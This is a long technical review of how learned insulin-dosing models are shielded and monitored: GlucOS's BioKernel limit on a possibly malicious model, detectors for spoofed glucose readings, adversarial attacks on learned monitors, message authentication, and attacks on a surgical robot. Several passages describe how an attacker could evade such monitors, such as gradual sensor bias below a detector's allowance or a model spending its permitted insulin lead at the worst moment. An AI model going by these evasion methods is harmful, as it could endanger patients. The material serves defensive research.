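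The design trusts the glucose sensor and its driver, the pump hardware, the links between the devices, and the phone's operating system. It also relies on the Swift programming language to isolate the model's code from the rest of the app. Running the model as a separate process would isolate it better, but iOS lacks the functions the team needed to do this.

The trusted core, the BioKernel, sits between the model and the pump. In 2024 it had about 4,000 lines of code, compared with 39,800 in Loop, an open-source insulin app with more features. By 2025 it had 5,100. A small core is easier to check, and nothing outside it should be able to cause an overdose.

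The main aim is to prevent low glucose. The goal in the 2024 paper was for glucose to be below 70 mg/dL less than 4% of the time, even under attack.

### How the shield limits the model

The shield relies on the observation that a given meal needs about the same total amount of insulin whichever algorithm calculates it. Because most of the variation in dosing comes from food, correct algorithms should deliver about the same total over several hours and differ mainly in timing. A learned model that detects a meal early can dose before glucose has risen much, whereas a simple controller responds only once glucose rises.

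GlucOS runs a simple controller beside the learned one. This reactive controller uses the PID method and works only from glucose readings and recorded insulin doses. Every five minutes, the system goes through four steps:

1. The BioKernel sends the recent readings and doses to both controllers.
2. Each controller returns an insulin delivery rate for the next 30 minutes.
3. The BioKernel adds up how much extra insulin the learned model has caused over the past three hours, compared with the reactive controller's orders.
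4. If this lead is within the limit, the pump follows the learned model. If not, the BioKernel cuts the rate until the lead fits.

The limit is three hours of the patient's background insulin. For each interval, the rule for overdoses is

delivered dose = *r* + the smaller of (*m* − *r*) and (3*b* − *L*),

where *r* is the reactive controller's dose, *m* is the learned model's dose, *b* is the background insulin needed per hour, and *L* is the lead that the model has already built up. A matching limit applies when the model gives too little.

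For a patient who needs 1 unit an hour, the largest possible lead is 3 units. If the reactive controller commands 1 unit an hour and a malicious model commands 10, the model's lead grows by 0.75 units every five minutes and reaches the limit after 20 minutes. From then on, the pump delivers only what the reactive controller commands. The lead would reach the limit sooner if the reactive controller cut its own rate in response to the extra insulin.

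At 50 mg/dL per unit, 3 extra units of insulin could lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, which would kill a patient who started at 120 if nothing offset it. According to the paper, the body's own glucose production should offset it. The liver keeps releasing glucose, which is why people need background insulin, and in this case it releases enough to raise the level by 50 mg/dL an hour, or 150 mg/dL over three hours. This cancels the effect of the extra insulin if the pump withholds the usual background flow during that time. The reactive controller should withhold it because it takes active insulin into account, so the patient would get three hours of insulin early but no more in total.

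Even when the insulin totals match, the timing may differ. Suppose the pump delivers all 3 units at once to a patient whose glucose is steady at 120, then nothing for three hours. If insulin acts evenly over six hours, the longest absorption time in the paper, glucose falls to about 83 before it recovers. If it acts evenly over four hours, glucose falls to about 64. These figures include the effect of background insulin already in the body. Exercise would lower glucose further, and Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction could still cause a low in the worst case.

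A fixed cap on doses has to be high enough for a large meal, so it is far too high for a patient who is asleep with steady glucose. In GlucOS, the permitted dose instead rises and falls with the dose the reactive controller orders. The limit also scales with the patient, so a small child who needs 0.2 units an hour has a maximum lead of 0.6 units.

The general idea is older than GlucOS. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a simple controller that engineers can verify backs up a complex one that they cannot. This is very useful for security because nobody has to find the learned model's worst behaviour in advance. The patient gets the same 3 units whether the model attempts a crude overdose or a backdoor with an unknown trigger causes one. However, the patient's safety now depends on the simple controller, its settings and its data.

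### Checking the pump's commands

If the pump driver sends a 3-unit command twice, the patient gets 6 units. The driver is a likely place for bugs, since it has about 14,500 lines of code and handles setup, alarms and errors as well as doses.

The BioKernel therefore records each command before passing it to the driver, then inspects the driver's messages on their way to the pump. It blocks any insulin command that it did not issue or that the driver has changed. If the driver fails to pass on a command to cancel a delivery, the BioKernel sends the cancellation to the pump itself, because insulin keeps flowing while the system waits. The team had wanted the checking software only to block messages, but decided that safety justified the extra code.

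Venugopalan and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 seminar that simulators do not model pump drivers, so they attached a real Omnipod pump to a stuffed animal. They altered the driver to add, drop and modify insulin commands, and the BioKernel detected every manipulation. They also logged an unmodified driver for a week on a person using GlucOS and found no false alarms. The bench test is convincing for the kinds of tampering the designers had in mind, but they don't report how many manipulations they tried, and they wrote both the attacks and the defence. The 2025 version moves malicious drivers to an appendix and concentrates on malicious models.

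When the BioKernel detects a bad driver, it switches to manual mode. The pump delivers only background insulin, the user decides on any other dose, and only the user can turn automation back on. This prevents an automated overdose, but it also lets a malicious driver switch off automatic dosing at any time.

### Comparing expected and observed glucose

The shield depends on an estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity, but the actual sensitivity can change within minutes. During exercise, muscles use glucose without needing insulin. The pump's tube can also enter a vein, which makes the insulin act faster. If one unit now lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL instead of 50, a lead of 3 units is more dangerous because it lowers glucose by 300 mg/dL instead of 150. The reactive controller's doses are also too large.

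GlucOS therefore calculates how much glucose should have changed, given the recorded insulin doses, and compares this with the sensor. It requires that

expected change − observed change ≤ 30 mg/dL.

If the recorded insulin should have lowered glucose by 20 mg/dL but the reading fell by 55, the difference is −20 − (−55) = 35, and the pump stops delivering insulin. Delivery resumes if the difference returns to the permitted range within two hours. If it doesn't, the system alerts the user and switches to manual mode.

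The 2024 version applied the threshold per hour and raised the target glucose by up to 10 mg/dL for smaller differences. The 2025 version measures the difference over 30 minutes, which makes the check less sensitive to gradual changes. A difference that grows by 40 mg/dL an hour would exceed the 2024 limit but reach only 20 mg/dL in 30 minutes.

This check protects against wrong assumptions about the patient's body, not directly against a malicious model. The BioKernel bases its prediction on how much insulin the pump has delivered, so after an overdose it predicts a large fall in glucose. If glucose then falls by that amount, the check passes.

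In 2024 the team tested the check by giving the dosing software wrong values for the insulin sensitivity of 21 virtual patients. Time in range averaged 57.56% without the check and 80.54% with it. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the virtual patients used their exact sensitivity to calculate doses in manual mode, while a real person who is out running can only guess theirs. The team dropped the experiment from the 2025 version and wrote that existing simulators do not support changes in physiology.

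The evidence from real use is more informative, though it comes from one person, whom the paper calls Bob. Over 90 days in 2024, the difference exceeded the limit about 1,600 times, or 9.0% of the time (roughly two hours a day). The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so none led to manual mode. The team examined one week and attributed all five episodes that week to exercise. This suggests the check responds to real changes in the body, but it would be useful to know how much high glucose the interruptions caused.

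### Warning the user before a low

The user is the last defence, because only eating sugar can quickly correct a low that is already developing. The BioKernel fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extends it by 15 minutes. If glucose has fallen steadily from 100 to 80 over those 20 minutes, the line reaches 65, and the phone warns the user while the reading is still 80.

Six students with type 1 diabetes used only these alerts for two months. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or by about 16 minutes a day, and it fell for all six. They already had alarms from their own sensors, so the improvement was beyond what those alarms provided. However, the study had no comparison group, and people who know they are being studied may watch their glucose more closely. The study also did not involve an attack.

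Some of the practical lessons may be more reliable than the numbers. The first version chose the alert settings for the students. When they were later able to change the settings, five of the six did. The first version also sent alerts from a separate app that needed an internet connection, and one participant received none on a canoeing trip. The team then moved the alerts into the BioKernel. This made the trusted core larger, but the alerts are a last defence and no longer depend on a mobile signal.

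### Malicious models in the simulator

To test the shield, the team trained a neural network for each of the 21 virtual patients, including adults, adolescents and children. They then multiplied or divided the networks' doses by ten and ran the same scenarios with and without the shield.

| Dosing method | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Reactive controller alone | 82.48% |
| Honest model, no shield | 88.44% |
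| Honest model with shield | 86.84% |
| Ten times too much insulin, no shield | 0% |
| Ten times too much insulin, with shield | 78.22% |
| One-tenth of the insulin, no shield | 23.32% |
| One-tenth of the insulin, with shield | 73.89% |

Without the shield, the overdosing model kept every virtual patient's glucose below 70 mg/dL the whole time, which would have been fatal. With the shield, average time in range stayed above the usual clinical goal of 70%.

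The reported results do not show that GlucOS met its own safety goal of keeping time below 70 mg/dL under 4%. Venugopalan and colleagues give the shielded patients' time in range but no average for time below 70 mg/dL. The remaining 21.78% could be mostly high glucose, mostly low or a mixture, and if even a fifth of it was low, patients would have exceeded the 4% limit. A doctor would want the figure for lows first, because a model that gives too much insulin seems more likely to cause lows than highs.

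The table also shows the risk of installing a learned model. With the shield on, a benign model raises time in range by about 4.4 percentage points over the reactive controller alone, while an overdosing model lowers it by about 4.3. A user who doubts that a model is benign might reasonably prefer the reactive controller.

When the model is not malicious, the shield lowers time in range by an average of 1.6 points. Adults and children kept most of the network's benefit, but adolescents lost nearly all of it. Their time in range was 85.23% with the unshielded network, 82.38% with the shield and 81.98% with the reactive controller alone. A longer limit would presumably restore some of the benefit but allow a larger overdose. The paper reports results only for a three-hour limit.

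### One person on the full system

Bob is the only person who has used GlucOS to deliver insulin. He started in November 2023 with the reactive controller and switched to the learned model at the end of January 2024. One of the designers, an endocrinologist, wrote rules for stopping the study, and the team met with Bob every week to check his data.

In 67 days on the reactive controller, Bob's glucose was in range 96.35% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 0.67% of the time. In one week on the learned model with the shield, the figures were 97.22% and zero. These are excellent results, but they are weak evidence that the learned model helped, since Bob was already doing very well and a single week can easily be better than average. His last week on the reactive controller, at 91.90% in range, was worse than average for no obvious reason.

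During the week with the learned model, the two controllers agreed 33.0% of the time, the pump followed the learned model 39.9% of the time, and it followed the reactive controller the other 27.1%. The shield therefore overruled the model more than a quarter of the time, even though nobody was attacking the system. The team considers this a suitable balance, but it may also mean that the model often mispredicted, or that the limit is tight enough to block some useful doses.

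By July 2025 Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model similar to the one in OpenAPS. The shield allows such a change without a new safety analysis, which is a strength of the design. But because of the switch, there is only a short published record of a neural network dosing a person through GlucOS. There is also no test in which a malicious model controlled a person's pump, and such a test would be hard to justify ethically.

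### What the proofs cover

The team used formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They proved 31 properties of eight functions, including the functions that limit the learned model, calculate active insulin and deliver doses. One property requires at least 4.2 minutes between small automatic doses. Another requires the background flow of insulin to stop if current or predicted glucose reaches a shut-off threshold.

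The process uncovered nine bugs. Seven involved commands with invalid values, such as a negative dose or a delivery that ended before it began. If a user entered the same start and end time for a background rate, the software could try to divide by zero. The other bugs involved poor error handling. None of the nine was in the core algorithms, where the team had expected most of them to be. Ordinary testing might have found some of these bugs, but testers tend to miss the unusual settings that a tired user might enter.

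One of the proofs' three important limits is that they apply to a copy of the code. The team wrote the proofs in Dafny, and no automatic translator exists between Swift and Dafny, so they translated the functions by hand, line by line, and tested both versions. A translation error could leave a bug in the app that the Dafny copy lacks.

The proofs also assume that the settings are right for the patient. If someone enters a background rate of 2 units an hour for a patient who needs 1, the maximum lead doubles from 3 units to 6. The proofs still hold because the software correctly enforces the higher limit, so an attacker who could change this setting could raise the limit without defeating the shield.

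The assumption about sensor accuracy is the weakest. The proof for the comparison of expected and observed glucose requires every reading to be within 10% of the true value. The 2024 paper gives the Dexcom G7's average error as 8.2%. With an average that high, many readings are likely to be off by more than 10%, so the guarantee probably lapses fairly often in normal use.

### Attacks the team did not try

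Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle attacks are possible but say they focused on extreme ones because those do the most harm. That is certainly true without a shield, but with one, a tenfold overdose may be among the easier attacks to contain, since it uses up the permitted lead within minutes and the reactive controller then has hours to compensate. A subtler attack could wait to use the lead until the worst moment, such as just before exercise or after the user falls asleep.

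The three-hour window may also leave a gap. Because old doses drop out of the calculation, a malicious model can keep adding an average of 1 unit an hour even if the reactive controller orders none. That is just enough to stop the liver's glucose production from raising a low level. The model might therefore be able to hold a patient's glucose slightly above the shut-off threshold for hours, where a short walk could cause a dangerous low. Whether this would work depends on details of the reactive controller, and the team could test it in their existing simulator. Searching for the model that does the most damage within the limit would be a much stronger test than multiplying doses by ten.

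All of the protections also need accurate glucose readings. A falsely high reading can raise both controllers' doses, leaving little difference between them for the shield to limit. The check on expected glucose would not stop a reading frozen at 180 mg/dL either, because it acts only when glucose falls more than expected. A smaller fall doesn't trigger it, since a recent meal could have the same effect.

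## Safety monitors that read corrupted data

GlucOS treats its glucose sensor as trustworthy. Venugopalan and colleagues call sensor tampering an important but separate problem, and several designers of safety monitors have also set it aside. But a false reading that causes a wrong dose can also make that dose look safe to a monitor that uses the same reading.

### One, two and three sensors

Suppose a patient's glucose is 60 mg/dL and an attacker makes the sensor report 120. If this is the only sensor, the monitor receives an ideal value. Unless the reading jumped suddenly, nothing about it looks wrong.

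If a second, untouched sensor reads 60 while the corrupted one reads 120, the monitor can detect the conflict but cannot determine which sensor is wrong. The patient needs sugar if the true glucose level is 60 and no treatment if it is 120.

A third glucose sensor lets the monitor detect low blood sugar even if an attacker corrupts one of the others. If the corrupted sensor reads 120 and the other two correctly read 60 and 62, the median is 62, so the monitor can stop the insulin. The average would be 81, which would hide the low. With one corrupted sensor out of three, the median always lies between the two true readings, however extreme the false one is. But an attacker who controls two of the three can make the median 120 by setting both to 120.

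If its sensors are identical, a monitor needs three to tolerate one corrupted sensor and five to tolerate two. Secure state estimation, the study of how to infer a system's state from partly falsified measurements, extends this requirement to channels of different kinds. To tolerate *q* corrupted channels, the state must be recoverable from the channels that remain after any 2*q* channels are removed.

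If an attacker controls *q* channels, the readings may also be consistent with a different *q* channels being corrupt. The monitor can tell which group is corrupt only from the channels outside both, so those left after removing any 2*q* channels must provide enough information to decide. With two sensors, one of them corrupt, no channels are left.

Extra channels help only if they carry the right information. A heart rate monitor cannot replace a glucose sensor, because many glucose levels are compatible with the same heart rate. The channels must also fail independently. Three sensors that report through one phone do not protect against an attacker who controls the phone, and three from one faulty production line could be wrong together.

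### A proof about switching to a fallback

The 2*q* condition comes from work by Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) later applied it to systems that switch between a learned controller and a trusted fallback. The setting was mobile phone networks, where a learned controller might balance the load between neighbouring base stations.

The theorem concerns a monitor that lets the learned controller run until the system leaves a predefined safe zone. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against *q* corrupted channels if and only if the state can be recovered after removing any 2*q* channels. The proof that this condition is necessary constructs an attack under which a safe history and a dangerous one produce exactly the same measurements. No software can tell the two histories apart, however much data or computing power it has.

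A monitor can still avoid disaster by acting on the worst state that fits the measurements. In one simulation, any load above 1 counted as an overload. A monitor that acted on the attacker's preferred explanation of the measurements never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 52.9. A worst-case monitor switched at step 13 and kept the load below 0.6. However, the attacker could force the switch at any time, so the network lost the benefit of the learned controller.

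The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The network follows a linear model, and the measurements contain no noise.
- The monitor switches without delay.
- The attacker corrupts the same channels throughout.
- The attacker knows the system exactly and can use the learned controller to push it into the hidden dangerous state.

None of these assumptions describes a patient well, because the body responds nonlinearly, sensors are noisy, and nobody has an exact model of a person's metabolism. In the network simulations, a 1% error in the attacker's model exposed the attack 92% of the time. The difficulty of modeling a patient might expose attackers too, but it would also make the monitor's own calculations less accurate.

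The impossibility result carries over to noisy readings better than the guarantee does. Noise does not help a monitor distinguish two histories that produce the same readings, so a hospital should not expect a better algorithm to make up for a missing measurement. The guarantee weakens because the monitor may occasionally reject the true explanation.

Acting on the worst case is also harder in medicine. If two glucose sensors read 120 and 60 mg/dL, the pump can suspend insulin in case the lower reading is true. But an attacker who forges the 60 for hours can keep the patient off insulin long enough to cause ketoacidosis. If the readings are 60 and 250, no dose is safe for both, so the patient needs a fingerstick test.

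Al-Eryani's analysis also shows why fingersticks are valuable. If the designer knows in advance which channels an attacker cannot reach, and those channels are enough to recover the state, the monitor can tolerate corruption in all the others at once. In a simulated network of six cells, a monitor with two trusted counters could tolerate only one corrupted channel. Adding a third trusted counter let it tolerate corruption in all six untrusted channels.

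A glucose meter with its own screen can serve the same purpose for a patient, so one trusted meter may be more useful than several extra sensors connected to the same phone. However, a patient who tests twice a day may go 12 hours between trustworthy readings, and a false reading can cause low blood sugar much sooner than that.

A safety monitor still needs a trusted measurement when its data is encrypted, because encryption can show only that a reading came unchanged from the right sensor. A sensor under a sleeping patient's arm can send a false low that passes every such check.

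Agreement between components can be equally misleading. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, five software agents checked one another's reports, and all five accurately reported what they had inferred from false measurements. Their trust scores stayed at 0.48 or above while the network went far outside its safe limits. When one agent was wrong, its score fell to 0.02. A pump, a phone and a cloud service that all show 120 may likewise be repeating one false reading.

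### Learned monitors with medical rules

Research on learned insulin monitors began with the problem of catching unsafe commands from a faulty or compromised controller. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem, assuming that the sensor data were correct or protected by some other defence. Their monitor checked each command against rules about the patient's state, with thresholds fitted to the individual patient. In simulation, the monitor prevented 54% of hazards.

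In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) then examined what happens when someone alters the monitor's own inputs. The table condenses the 12 rules they used.

| Patient's glucose | Active insulin | Unsafe command | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Any | Anything except stopping insulin | Low glucose |
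| Below target and falling | Any | Increase insulin | Low glucose |
| Below target and falling | Steady or rising | Keep insulin the same | Low glucose |
| Above target and rising | Steady or falling | Decrease insulin or keep it the same | High glucose |
| Above target and falling | Any | Decrease insulin | High glucose |
| Above target | Any | Stop insulin | High glucose |

These rules are easy to check but crude. With unaltered inputs, a monitor that used only the rules had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.56 in two simulators. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed hazards and false alarms. A neural network that read the last 30 minutes of data scored 0.93 and 0.95.

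The network was much easier to fool than those scores suggest. In one example, the controller ordered the pump to keep insulin the same, and the monitor correctly classified this command as unsafe with 93.39% confidence. The fast gradient sign method then altered the monitor's inputs by an amount too small to see easily on a graph, and the monitor classified the same command as safe with 99.98% confidence.

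To make the networks more robust, the team added the rules to their training. The new loss function was

loss = ordinary loss + *w* × |monitor's verdict − rules' verdict|,

where the verdict is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and *w* sets how much the rules count. If the network calls a command safe when a rule forbids it, the penalty is *w*. The rules shape the network during training but do not overrule it afterwards.

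This reduced the robustness error, the share of verdicts that change when someone alters the input, by up to 54.2% on average. If an attack had flipped 20 of 100 verdicts, a reduction of that size would leave about nine flipped. The measure counts changes in both directions, so it does not show how many of the remaining flips hid a real danger.

The team concluded that the rules improved robustness without sacrificing accuracy, but their results were mixed. With the rules, the F1 score on unaltered data for a network that remembers past readings fell from 0.93 to 0.86 in one simulator and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the other. The score for a simpler type of network rose in both simulators.

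The study also included a black-box attack, which computed the changes using a substitute network trained on the monitor's outputs. The memory-based monitors were about half as vulnerable to this attack as to the white-box attack, and the other monitors were barely affected.

Medical rules can make a monitor less sensitive to tiny changes in its input, but they cannot correct a large false reading. Suppose a patient's glucose is 60 mg/dL, the target is 120 and the sensor reports 130. The monitor should apply the rule that requires the pump to stop insulin below 70. Instead, it applies the rule for glucose above target, which classes stopping insulin as unsafe, so it would flag the action the patient needs.

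### Forecasting a hazard before it happens

*KnowSafe*, from the same research group, can also replace a dangerous command. Neural networks forecast the patient's state 30 minutes and two hours ahead. If either forecast enters a dangerous range, a planning algorithm searches for a smooth glucose trajectory back to the safe range, rejecting any that changes faster than a body's glucose plausibly could. Another network then converts the trajectory into insulin doses.

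*KnowSafe* prevented hazards in 92.8% of 6,545 simulations in which a fault or attack would otherwise have caused one, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a learned system without the medical knowledge. Glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 44 simulations but never below 54. In simulations without a hazard, *KnowSafe* intervened unnecessarily 5.4% of the time and caused no new hazards.

*KnowSafe* did even better against stealthy attacks, in which the simulated attacker knew how the defence worked and stopped whenever continuing would trigger it. Glucose stayed in range in every simulation with *KnowSafe*, but went out of range in 2,958 simulations with the learned system and 5,026 with a defence that forecast only one step ahead. *KnowSafe* did better because its long forecast forced the attacker to stop while the patient still had time to recover.

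That result is impressive, but the attacks targeted the controller, and *KnowSafe* still received the true glucose readings. The attacker also chose from a fixed list of faults and decided only when to stop. A search for the most harmful sequence of small changes would have been a harder test.

A separate experiment did corrupt the sensor. The team put a detector in front of *KnowSafe* that adds up the differences between forecast and actual readings:

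new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + |reading − forecast| − allowance).

The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up in the total. If the allowance is 5 mg/dL and the alarm threshold is 30, each reading that is 15 away from the forecast adds 10 to the total, and the fourth such reading in a row triggers the alarm. Once the detector raised an alarm, the system discarded the suspect data and estimated the patient's state from earlier readings.

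The success rate fell from 92.8% to 88.7%, which the team reasonably calls comparable, but the share of simulations with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose fivefold, from 0.7% to 3.5%. The increase in low glucose probably matters more to a patient.

The team found that attacks large enough to cause harm quickly were detected within a few readings, while small, lasting errors did not endanger the patient. An error that grows gradually might endanger the patient without being detected. With an allowance of 5, an attacker could keep every reading 4 mg/dL above the forecast without adding to the total. If each forecast starts from the previous false reading, the error could reach 60 mg/dL in 75 minutes.

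These simulations also covered a night after dinner, with no further meals or exercise. This makes false readings much easier to spot, because food is the main reason genuine readings differ from a forecast.

### Why a meal can look like an attack

Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, dealt with meals directly. Their detector uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next reading from a model of the patient, then corrects its estimate when the reading arrives. The gap between the reading and the prediction is the residual. The detector raises an alarm when

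residual² ÷ normal variance of the residual > threshold.

Suppose the residual normally has a standard deviation of 3 mg/dL, so its variance is 9. The squared residual divided by the variance is 25 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.8 for a residual of 5 mg/dL and 36 ÷ 9 = 4 for a residual of 6 mg/dL. With the usual threshold of 3.84, only the residual of 6 sets off an alarm.

That threshold produces false alarms on 5% of normal readings. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, which means about 14 false alarms a day. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold in this example, assuming that the normal errors follow a bell curve.

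| False alarms per reading | Residual needed for an alarm | False alarms per day | Chance of catching one reading raised by 6 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9 mg/dL | About 14 | 52% |
| 1% | 7.7 mg/dL | About 3 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 mg/dL | About 1 every 3 or 4 days | 10% |

Patients would not tolerate 14 false alarms a day for long, and if they switched the alarms off, they would no longer be warned of an attack. But settings that keep false alarms to a tolerable number miss most single errors of this size. An attack that lasts for several readings gives the detector more chances to catch it, although the filter also moves its estimate towards each false reading, which may gradually make the error harder to detect.

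A meal interferes with this test because it raises glucose in a way the model does not account for. If the filter predicts 120 and the sensor reads 140, the patient may have eaten, or an attacker may have added 20 to the reading. Entering the meal into the system helps, but people often misjudge their carbohydrate intake, and the error appears in the residual.

Tosun and colleagues therefore raise the threshold at the start of an announced meal. They collect seven readings over about half an hour and use the residuals to estimate the meal's true size. The filter then recalculates its predictions with the new estimate, and the threshold returns to normal.

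In the simulation, a patient ate 75 grams of carbohydrate but reported 60. Without an attack, the detector estimated 72 grams. In the other run, an attacker began raising the readings at the start of the meal and slowly increased the error to 40 mg/dL. The detector initially counted part of this false rise as food and overestimated the meal at 79 grams, but it still detected the attack soon after the threshold returned to normal. If the threshold had stayed high for the whole meal, the detector would have caught the attack much later, and an attacker who stopped in time could have gone undetected.

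The simulation covered one patient eating one meal, with the meal's time announced exactly and its size to within 20 grams. It also used a linear model of the patient, which suited the filter. An attacker who knows the model fully may be able to choose false readings that do not raise the alarm rate, and the team left such attacks for later work.

This method depends on a starting time that systems without meal announcements would not have. Even where announcements are required, people forget them. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) treats a missed announcement as a fault that a monitor should detect so that someone can correct it. A forged rise in glucose could produce the same warning. Asking "Have you eaten?" before giving insulin would be an easy check, since the patient usually knows the answer and the attacker cannot change it through the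 sensor. The check would be less useful at night, when the patient may be asleep.

### Choosing whose data to learn from

More recent detectors learn from patient records what normal readings look like. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, found that training on as many patients as possible can make a detector worse. People's glucose varies so much that a detector trained on everyone may accept almost any reading.

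In one study, researchers used records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes to attack a neural network that predicts glucose. They used false readings meant to make normal glucose look high. In six of the patients, when they had not eaten recently, the attack's success rate ranged from 67.4% for the most resistant patient to 100%. The researchers grouped all 12 patients by how strongly the attack affected their predictions and trained detectors on data from the three least vulnerable.

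Recall, the share of false readings that a detector catches, rose by 27.5% for one type of detector and 16.8% for another. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, hardly changed. The third detector already caught every false reading, and still did with 75% less training data.

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to intensive care records, where the attacked networks predicted death or sepsis. It also added some attacked readings from the less vulnerable patients to the training data, to keep the detector from learning too narrow a definition of normal. Average recall rose by 16.2% against black-box attacks and by 3.93% against white-box attacks. Precision was maintained except in the detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data.

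"White-box" here means that the attacker knows the prediction network. The team assumed that the attacker is unaware of the detector and doesn't try to avoid it, which is a generous assumption for a defence that might go into a product sold to thousands of people. The false readings had to be physiologically possible, but an attacker who could test them against a copy of the detector would probably find some that it missed.

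Selective training may also distribute false alarms unfairly. In the 2025 study, two of the three patients chosen for training had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose in their groups. A detector trained mainly on steady patients could mistake another patient's genuine highs and lows for attacks. Overall precision can stay the same even if most false alarms go to people with unstable glucose, for whom ignoring a real warning is most dangerous.

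### When the patient differs from the training data

A monitor can fail on an unfamiliar patient even if every reading is accurate. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much unfamiliar patients affect learned controllers. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, each on one simulated patient from every combination of age group and diabetes type, then tested the controllers on patients not used in training.

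For seven of the eight algorithms, average time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. One controller went from 87.28% on the training patients to 76.73% on the others. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time on either group, so it had less room to decline. Training on one patient is an extreme test, but it isolates the problem well. Nobody attacked these controllers, and all had trained under safety constraints.

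A wrong assumption about a patient can do the same harm as a false reading. Suppose a controller has a target of 110 mg/dL and calculates doses as if one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a true reading of 210, it orders 2 units. If each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 80, the patient ends up at 50. A patient with the expected sensitivity would also end up at 50 if their true glucose was 150 and an attacker made the sensor report 210.

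Kwon and colleagues added a predictive shield to account for differences between patients. For each likely dose, a neural network forecasts glucose over the next two hours. It combines several general patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit the patient's recent data. The shield makes a dose less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks all insulin and calls for carbohydrate.

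In simulated type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six algorithms and lowered it very slightly for two. The largest gains, around 14 points, came in type 2 diabetes with a pump. A shield based on fixed rules often did worse than no shield, because it gave too much insulin for highs and then too much food for the resulting lows.

The predictive shield was less reliable with a bad controller because it mostly adjusts the controller's preferences instead of choosing a dose independently. With three algorithms, it also made glucose more variable in patients without a pump, although time in range improved.

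The team proves a safety guarantee for doses that the shield permits. The shield's limit is 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the level where low glucose begins. For example, if there is at least a 95% chance that the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high, there is at least a 95% chance that glucose will stay at or above 70. The forecasts in the simulator were off by an average of only 2.82 mg/dL, but the team warns that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts invalid.

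False readings could break the guarantee more directly, because the network adds its predicted changes to the latest glucose reading. Suppose a patient's glucose is 90, the sensor reports 150, and a dose will lower glucose by 40. The forecast is 110, so the shield allows the dose, but the patient's glucose falls to 50. The forecast is too high by 60, which is six times the margin.

Adapting the shield to each patient could add to the danger. If the readings freeze while the pump delivers insulin, insulin will appear to have no effect on the patient. A shield that learned from those readings might permit larger doses, and its forecasts could stay wrong for a while after the true readings returned. Kwon and colleagues did not test false readings, but they have released their simulator, so other researchers could test them.

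## Commands, displays and alarms between machine and clinician

Trusted sensors and a sound monitor protect a patient only if the resulting command reaches the pump unchanged. Messages to the supervising clinician matter just as much, because a nurse who sees a false blood pressure reading or never hears an alarm has no reason to intervene.

### Delay, loss, alteration and forgery

An attacker who can reach a message can delay, drop or change it, or forge a new one. The harm depends on what the message was for. If an insulin pump misses a dose command, the controller can order the dose again five minutes later, but if it misses a command to cancel a dose, the insulin keeps flowing. A surgical robot has much less time to recover from a lost or late message. If the surgeon's hand moves at 50 mm a second and the instrument moves at the same speed, a 0.3-second delay leaves the instrument 15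 mm behind. A lost alarm is especially dangerous because silence usually means that the patient is well.

Encryption, the usual defense, hides a message from people who lack the key but does not necessarily stop them from changing it. Some common methods combine each bit of the message with a secret bit, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. A dose of 2 units is 00000010 in binary. An attacker who flips the fifth bit from the left in the encrypted message changes the dose to 00001010, or 10 units, without reading the message or learning the key.

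Authentication prevents this. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from everything in the message:

tag = *F*(key, message number, time, command).

The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce the right tag for a changed or invented command. The pump can detect a replay because it has already handled that message number, and it can use the time to reject a command that is too old.

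| Interference | Encryption alone | Authentication with a number and time |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | No protection | The receiver can reject a late message but cannot make it arrive sooner |
| Loss | No protection | The receiver notices a gap when the next message arrives |
| Alteration | Unreliable | The receiver rejects the message |
| Forgery | Unreliable | The receiver rejects the message |

Lost messages need a different remedy. Designers can have the machine send a signal at fixed intervals, so that a missing signal sets off an alarm. The receiver also needs a safe action to take while it waits, which may be hard to define for a surgical robot in the middle of a stitch.

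Both methods protect a message only while it travels from sender to receiver. An attacker who controls the phone, the surgeon's console or the robot's own computer can send a harmful command with a valid tag.

### Attacks on the Raven II surgical robot

The Raven II is a research robot that a person operates remotely. It had no learned controller in these experiments, so they tested the messages and the robot's safety checks. The University of Washington, which helped develop the robot, states that it is not in clinical use and has no FDA approval.

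In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci and colleagues (2015) interfered with the network link while volunteers used a teleoperated surgery robot to move rubber blocks on a pegboard. Flooding the link with useless data made the arms jerky and harder to control. In other attacks, the team changed the commands for how far an arm should move or rotate. Most of these attacks affected the robot immediately, according to Emsisoft's *Teleoperated surgery robots are vulnerable to malicious hijacking*. The team also took over the robot completely.

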